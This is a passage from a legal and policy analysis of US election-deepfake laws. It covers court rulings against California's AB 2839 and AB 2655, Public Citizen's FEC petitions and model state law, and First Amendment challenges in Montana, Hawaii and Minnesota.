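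On August 20, 2025, Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, the platform law. He reasoned that publishers decide whether to take down posts, so penalising a platform for leaving one up treats it as the publisher. Adding a label is similar to editing, and the reporting system existed only to support the removal and labelling duties. Because Section 230 settled the case, Mendez did not consider whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers, but the agreement ends if an appeals court overturns the ruling.

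California argues on appeal that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice about covered posts. Alliance Defending Freedom replies that taking away that choice is the problem. The reply is persuasive because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, has already ruled that making a service liable for failing to remove content treats it as the publisher of that content.

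Nine days later, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, the ban on distribution, on its face and as applied to the challengers. He found that the law was content-based because it covered particular subjects, such as candidates and ballots, and because it distinguished true depictions from false ones. It was viewpoint-based because it punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not those that could help one. It also discriminated between speakers, since candidates and broadcasters could use disclaimers that were unavailable to everyone else.

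California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws, which target speech the Constitution does not protect. Judge Mendez answered that defamation law compensates people for harm they have suffered, whereas AB 2839 covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm. Fraud requires that someone relied on a lie and lost something as a result, and AB 2839 required neither. His biggest objection to the comparison was that almost anyone who saw a fake could sue over it, which invited malicious cases.

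Applying strict scrutiny, Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and found the state's interest compelling, citing robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that had told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. The law failed because California had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate. Public figures could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. The state could pay for public education, or rely on fact-checking and on tools such as X's Community Notes, in which users add corrections to posts. California's expert testified that deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too fast for a government to counter. The challengers' expert replied that crowd-sourced corrections were already working at scale, and Mendez found that California had no substantial evidence to the contrary.

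Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might survive. One would cover false speech that actually interferes with or intimidates voters. Another would cover lies about when, where and how to vote. A third would limit lawsuits to candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech.

California defended the satire label as an ordinary disclosure, like the notices that name an ad's sponsor. Mendez held that compelled labels on political speech also face strict scrutiny, and wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke." The label had to be as large as the largest text in the video, so it would have filled the screen on many videos.

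California also argued that the challengers' work was obviously parody and so fell outside the law. This was hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that a voter might have thought the Harris video was real. At the hearing, its lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video. Mendez treated the uncertainty as evidence that the law was unconstitutionally vague. He added that nobody can reliably predict what will harm a candidate's prospects, because a fake that offends some voters may please others.

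### The appeal and the 2026 rewrite

California appealed on September 19, 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in June that the AB 2839 case was pending before the Ninth Circuit. That seems to be a mistake, because the challengers' brief lists only questions about AB 2655, and MediaPost's *California To Court* likewise describes a request to reinstate AB 2655. The committee also attributed the AB 2839 decision to the as-applied challenge, although Mendez had found the law invalid on its face as well. The committee was right that the injunction protects only the named challengers, so other speakers would have to bring their own cases and cite the ruling.

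The legislature has since rewritten AB 2839 to answer many of the judge's criticisms. AB 502, by Pellerin and Berman, passed the Senate 30–9 and the Assembly 61–17, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026). It took effect on September 19, 2026, in time for the November election. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026), the bill cuts the period covered before an election from 120 days to 30, and ordinary recipients can no longer sue. The test is now whether the content would be material to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the election, rather than whether it is likely to harm a candidate, so flattering fakes are covered too. Satire no longer needs a label if a reasonable person would recognise it.

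These changes bring AB 2839 closer to AB 730, but AB 2839 is still stricter. A rival candidate who does not appear in the fake can sue, and a label still does not protect someone who distributes a serious fake of an opponent. In the last 30 days of a campaign, a fake that carries AB 730's notice can comply with section 20010 but still violate section 20012.

### How much of the ruling would apply to AB 730

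The Senate Judiciary Committee was too confident when it saw no reason to believe that *Kohls* put section 20010 at risk, although AB 730 would avoid several of the objections that defeated AB 2839.

AB 730 is much less exposed to the charge of viewpoint discrimination, because it also covers deception that favours a candidate. Intent to injure the candidate's reputation is enough for a hostile fake, though, while a flattering one requires intent to deceive a voter. The vagueness ruling also applies less readily, because AB 730 depends on what the distributor intended and how a reasonable person would understand the recording, and does not require anyone to predict its effect on the vote. The Section 230 ruling does not threaten AB 730, because the law disclaims any effect on platforms' rights.

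Satirists are also better off, since they need no label. But the law does not explain how a court should treat a parody that many viewers believe. Kohls's video would raise that problem under AB 730 if he posted it in October.

The label rule is harder to defend. AB 730 requires the same minimum label size that Mendez found excessive, and the rule would apply to a campaign that used realistic AI footage to dramatise an opponent's real voting record. California could argue that a label on a serious campaign ad would not spoil a joke and resembles the disclosures that campaigns already make. But Mendez's view that compelled labels face strict scrutiny was not limited to comedy.

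AB 730 is also content-based, so California would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. A challenger could cite every alternative that defeated AB 2839, including defamation suits, fact-checking and voter education. A challenger could also cite the advice that Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, gave California legislators in 2018, which was that candidates should agree not to use deepfakes and should call out groups that did.

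California could best defend AB 730 by arguing that it already resembles one of the narrower laws Mendez proposed, because only the candidate in the recording can sue. But Mendez described candidates "actually harmed by unprotected false speech," and AB 730 allows an injunction without proof that the fake harmed anyone. Requiring that proof would make the law easier to defend in court, but it would also make it harder to stop a fake before it does damage.

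One trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and a different court might give more weight to the 60-day limit and the label exemption. California would still need evidence that the alternatives fail. The 2026 committee analysis contains none, and on the constitutional question it adopts the committee's 2022 analysis.

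## Public Citizen's tracker and model law

Public Citizen began its campaign against election deepfakes in May 2023, more than three years after the Texas and California laws took effect. It first asked a federal agency to act, and within months it was also offering state legislators a model bill.

### The petitions to the Federal Election Commission

On May 16, 2023, Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign-finance law, to declare that an existing federal statute covers deceptive deepfakes. The statute bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent.

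Public Citizen's first petition failed on June 22, when FEC commissioners split 3–3 over whether to invite public comment. The objections were that the statute might not give them the authority and that the petition had not cited the regulation Public Citizen wanted to change, according to the group's second petition, *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against “Fraudulent Misrepresentation”* (2023). The second petition, filed on July 13, cited the regulation. In August the commission voted unanimously to seek comment, Inside Political Law's *FEC Seeks Comment on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock* (2023) reported.

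The doubt about authority was reasonable, because the statute forbids impersonation but not lying. Public Citizen's *Comment on REG 2023-02* (2023) argued that a deepfake hides the true speaker, because a candidate appears to say words that a rival wrote. This argument fits a cloned voice well, but it fits another of the comment's examples less well: the fake images of Donald Trump hugging the government scientist Anthony Fauci that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted. The comment also conceded that a new rule would not apply to outside groups, because the statute covers only candidates and their agents.

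On September 19, 2024, the commission voted 3 to 1, with two abstentions, not to write a new rule, according to Torchinsky and Roberts in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. It instead adopted an interpretive rule. FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that, under this rule, the ban is "technology neutral" and applies to AI fakes as it does to forged signatures. The commission thus accepted Public Citizen's argument that the statute can apply to deepfakes, but it will decide each case separately and requires no label. In FEC's *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124* (2024), some of the commissioners said that the states were leading on the issue and cited the Texas law as an example.

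### The tracker, and whether Public Citizen called the 2019 laws templates

Public Citizen launched its tracker on November 20, 2023, the date on Common Dreams' (2023) copy of the press release. In the release, Public Citizen said that deepfake legislation had won "bipartisan support in every state where it has passed" and named California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. Its later release, *Indiana and New Mexico Enact New Anti-Deepfake Laws; Dozens More To Come*, again listed Texas and California among five states that others were joining.

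Neither release called the 2019 laws templates. Public Citizen came nearest to doing so in its October 2023 comment to the FEC, which said that the laws of California and Washington "seem to be good models for regulations" because they allow labelled deepfakes and exempt satire. The comment did not mention the Texas law, which does neither. Public Citizen cited Texas elsewhere, but as proof that both parties would vote for such a law.

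The model law is undated. According to the FEC comment of October 11, 2023, Public Citizen had already proposed one, so a version existed before the tracker. The text seems to borrow from statutes that Minnesota and Washington enacted in May 2023, which suggests that Public Citizen wrote it between May and October of that year. Public Citizen now publishes it in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* and offers staff help to adapt it to each state.

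### The model law beside the two statutes

Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* prohibits distributing an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate or party shortly before an election.

| | Texas SB 751 | California AB 730 | Model law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Video | Images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Election window | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
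| Subject of the fake | Any real person | A candidate | A candidate or political party |
| Test for a fake | Shows an action "that did not occur in reality" | Looks authentic and leaves a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" | Shows something that "did not actually occur in reality", or leaves a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" |
| Purpose | To deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | To injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter | To injure the reputation of the candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter" |
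| Knowledge of the fake | No separate test | Actual malice | "Knows or should have known" |
| Label that lifts the ban | None | "This video has been manipulated" | "This video has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" |
| Satire | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Enforcement | Prosecution, with up to a year in jail | Candidate can seek an injunction and damages | Candidate can seek an injunction; an election agency can impose fines |

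Most of the model law comes from California. Its exemptions for newscasts, news publications and satire follow AB 730, as does its rule that an audio label must play at the start, at the end and at least every two minutes. The model law defines "synthetic media" and "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", but three of its exemptions still use California's term "materially deceptive audio or visual media", which it never defines.

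The model law draws less on the Texas law. Its phrase about events that did not occur in reality resembles SB 751, though Public Citizen may have taken it from one of the 2023 statutes. The model law leaves out the Texas requirement of intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. That requirement seems to have spread separately. Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024), a staff summary, describes very similar tests in the laws of Indiana and Mississippi.

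The model law's term "synthetic media" probably comes from Washington's SB 5152. Neither 2019 law uses the term, but the Montana summary uses it to describe the Washington law, which Public Citizen had praised to the FEC. The model law's penalties resemble those in Minnesota's HF 1370, which sets separate tiers for repeat violations within five years, violations involving violence, and all other violations. Minnesota's maximum fines are $10,000, $3,000 and $1,000, and it adds prison terms. The model law's maximum fines are $10,000, $5,000 and $1,000, with no prison. Its top tier applies to people with "prior convictions". This makes little sense in a law that creates no crime, and the phrase looks like a remnant of the Minnesota text. Minnesota's law also has a 90-day window.

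California's AB 730 requires that a fake both look authentic and leave a fundamentally different impression from the original. The model law departs from this wording by joining its two tests with "or", so a fake has to meet only one of them. The change helps with a video generated from a text prompt, because a court does not need an original for comparison. It also means that, as under SB 751, the falsehood need not matter to voters. The *Stafford* court criticised the same gap in Texas's true source law.

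The model law's label rule is partly an improvement on California's. It requires only that an average viewer can easily read the label, and drops California's requirement that the label match the largest text on screen. But the label's wording does not suit every fake the law covers, because the definition includes fakes made with any "digital technology". Someone who posted a clip like the slowed Pelosi video might have to label an ordinary edit as the work of artificial intelligence.

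### A fake audio clip 45 days before the vote

Suppose a campaign for governor clones a rival candidate's voice and posts an unlabeled clip in which the rival seems to admit taking a bribe. The campaign wants voters to believe the clip, and the election is 45 days away.

This is not an offence under Texas's SB 751, because the clip is not a video and the 30-day period has not begun. California's law applies, and the rival could seek an injunction and damages. The campaign's best defence would be that the clip was generated from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with when judging whether it gives a "fundamentally different" impression.

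The model law removes that defence, because it is enough that the rival seems to say something they never said. But it does not let the rival recover damages, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1,000, which a well-funded campaign could treat as a cost of advertising. The injunction would therefore be the most important remedy, yet the model law omits AB 730's instruction that courts give these cases priority.

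A supporter who reposts the clip believing it is genuine would not be liable under the Texas or California law, but could be liable under the model law if a court decided that they should have known it was fake.

Public Citizen was clearly concerned about audio deepfakes. Its FEC comment cited a cloned voice of Paul Vallas, a 2023 candidate for mayor of Chicago, that seemed to condone police brutality, and fake audio clips that circulated late in Slovakia's election that year. A law modelled on SB 751, which covers only video, would not have applied to either case.

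### How far the laws spread

Public Citizen's own figures show how quickly states followed:

- End of 2023: five states.
- May 2024: Alabama becomes the 15th, according to a release that RNA News (2024) reposted.
- September 2024: 19 states have an enacted law in the Public Citizen tracker.
- February 2025: 21 states, according to the group's slides for Vermont legislators, Vermont Legislature's *In Support of S. 23* (2025).
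- May 2025: Montana becomes the 25th, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*.
- May 2026: Maryland becomes the 30th, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*.

A recount of Public Citizen's *Tracker* as of June 15, 2026 gives 33 states with at least one enacted law. The total is 31 without Hawaii, whose law a court struck down, and Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. Other lists differ; for example, WashU Law's *Political Media* includes a New Jersey law, missing from the tracker, that has criminal penalties for deepfakes.

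Louisiana's governor vetoed two of the bills in June 2024, and Virginia's governor vetoed two in March 2025. Louisiana enacted a different bill in June 2026, but the tracker still lists no enacted law for Virginia.

The tracker is less reliable on what happened to laws after they passed. It marks Hawaii's as "Struck down" but lists California's AB 2839 and AB 2655 as enacted, about ten months after Judge Mendez ruled against both. The omission does not change the number of states, since California still has AB 730, but a legislator looking for a law to copy would not learn from the tracker that a court had blocked the other two.

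### Evidence of influence

Most of the laws passed after Public Citizen's campaign began, but the campaign did not necessarily cause them. Image and voice generators were improving rapidly, and the fake Biden robocalls of January 2024 gave legislators a vivid example of their misuse. The States Project's *Ensure Voters Get Accurate Information* also offers a model bill that covers deepfakes, and legislators can copy other states' laws without consulting any advocacy group.

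Petitions are no better as evidence. In January 2024, Public Citizen and Common Cause, another advocacy group, petitioned election officials in three states to regulate deepfakes under existing law, according to Common Dreams' *Public Citizen and Common Cause Call On Alabama, Louisiana, and Wisconsin* (2024). Alabama and Wisconsin had new statutes by the end of May, but so did several states that received no petition.

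Direct contact and shared wording are more convincing evidence of Public Citizen's influence. In February 2025, Public Citizen testified in Vermont for S. 23, a bill with a 90-day window, an exemption for labeled media, injunctions and penalties. The bill became law in March 2026, two months after legislators received a copy of the *Kohls* ruling from the federal district court for the Eastern District of California. The title of Rhode Island's 2025 law includes "Deceptive and Fraudulent Synthetic Media," a phrase that combines two of the model law's terms.

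Montana has the most complete written record. In March 2024, a legislative committee there asked its staff for examples of laws from other states. The resulting memo, *Regulating the Use of AI in Elections* (Power, 2024), listed Texas and California among the first five states to act. Its list of sources included the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves legislators of both parties, but not Public Citizen.

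By August the committee's staff had a draft bill, the Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2024). Its definition of a deepfake matches the model law's almost word for word, including the "or" between the two tests and the phrase "or otherwise deceive a voter". The draft also covers political parties and anyone who "knew or should have known" that the media was a deepfake. Neither 2019 law has this combination. The wording almost certainly started with the model law or shares a source with it, though the draft does not name Public Citizen and its drafter may have found the language in another state's bill.

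Other parts of Montana's draft came from elsewhere, including a window covering the 60 days before the start of voting and possible felony prosecution for a third violation. The legislature kept both provisions when it enacted the bill as SB 25 in May 2025. The law combined a definition like Public Citizen's with criminal penalties that the model law does not contain.

### Montana's law in court

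Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, runs advertising for a political committee called Accountability in State Government. During the 2026 primaries, the committee sent mailers with altered pictures of candidates. Two showed candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins, and a third showed a candidate holding a petrol pump with a price of an "Arm" and a "Leg", according to *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026), written for Bartel and the committee.

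Three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation. Bartel and the committee sued on May 6. The commissioner then said he would dismiss the complaints, but the judge held that this did not end the case, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The Sixth Circuit identified a similar problem in Ohio, where a complaint alone could burden a speaker.

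Monforton and Schulman argued that SB 25 was harsher than the California and Hawaii laws that courts had already rejected, because it punished negligence and did not require that a fake be likely to harm anyone.

On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters issued a preliminary injunction. She accepted that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The order lets Bartel and the committee run their planned ads in the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). It covers only them, so Montana can still enforce SB 25 against other campaigns. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA*, a Supreme Court decision that limits judges' power to protect people who have not sued.

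### Hawaii and Minnesota

Judge Park had already struck down Hawaii's Act 191 in January 2026. The judge objected, among other things, that the act required only a "risk" of harm to a candidate's reputation or prospects, which the judge called "speculative and unquantifiable" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the act discriminated by speaker as well as by content.

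Minnesota's law, the apparent source of the model law's penalties, remains in force. Christopher Kohls, who had sued California over its 2024 laws, and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged Minnesota's law in 2024. Their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) argued that it criminalized protected speech in vague and overbroad terms. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law during the lawsuit because Franson had waited 16 months after its passage to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling did not establish that the law is constitutional. The same court had struck down Minnesota's ban on false statements about ballot questions in *281 Care Committee*.

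### The model law's weak points and Public Citizen's defence

The Montana ruling is the most direct warning for the model law because SB 25 has nearly the same definition. Watters found viewpoint discrimination even though the definition covers fakes that "otherwise deceive a voter", which could include flattering ones. AB 730 also pairs an intent to injure with an intent to deceive, so it now looks more vulnerable to a charge of viewpoint discrimination.

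The knowledge standard is another problem, because a candidate suing for defamation must prove actual malice, while the model law would let an agency fine someone who was merely careless. The model law also doesn't require harm or even a likelihood of harm, although Mendez and Park both objected to laws that set a low bar for harm. Its special rules for broadcasters and news publications are open to the complaint that Bartel's lawyers made about Montana's, which Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* quoted: "Institutional media may traffic in deepfakes; independent political speakers may not."

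The model law avoids some faults of the laws that courts struck down. *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, from the conservative think tank AEI, criticizes Hawaii for neglecting satirists. The model law answers much of that criticism by not requiring labels on satire. It also lets only the candidate depicted in a deepfake seek an injunction, whereas California's AB 2839 let almost any recipient sue.

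Public Citizen set out its constitutional defence in the 2023 FEC comment, before any of these rulings. It argued that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and that a deceptive deepfake is fraud because it tricks voters about who is speaking. The group said counter-speech works poorly against a deepfake because the candidate can offer only a self-interested denial of something voters believe they saw or heard. A label removes the deception without changing the rest of the message. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves.

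This defence suits the FEC petition better than the model law. The federal statute covers candidates and their agents who fraudulently misrepresent themselves, while the model law applies to everyone, including people who did not know that a recording was fake. The model law also does not require the reliance and loss that Mendez found missing from AB 2839. The comparison with *Citizens United* is imperfect too, because a notice of who paid for an ad does not require the advertiser to tell viewers that its content is fake.

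The argument about counter-speech is stronger, because a denial cannot easily undo the impression that a convincing recording leaves. But California and Hawaii offered similar expert evidence and lost.
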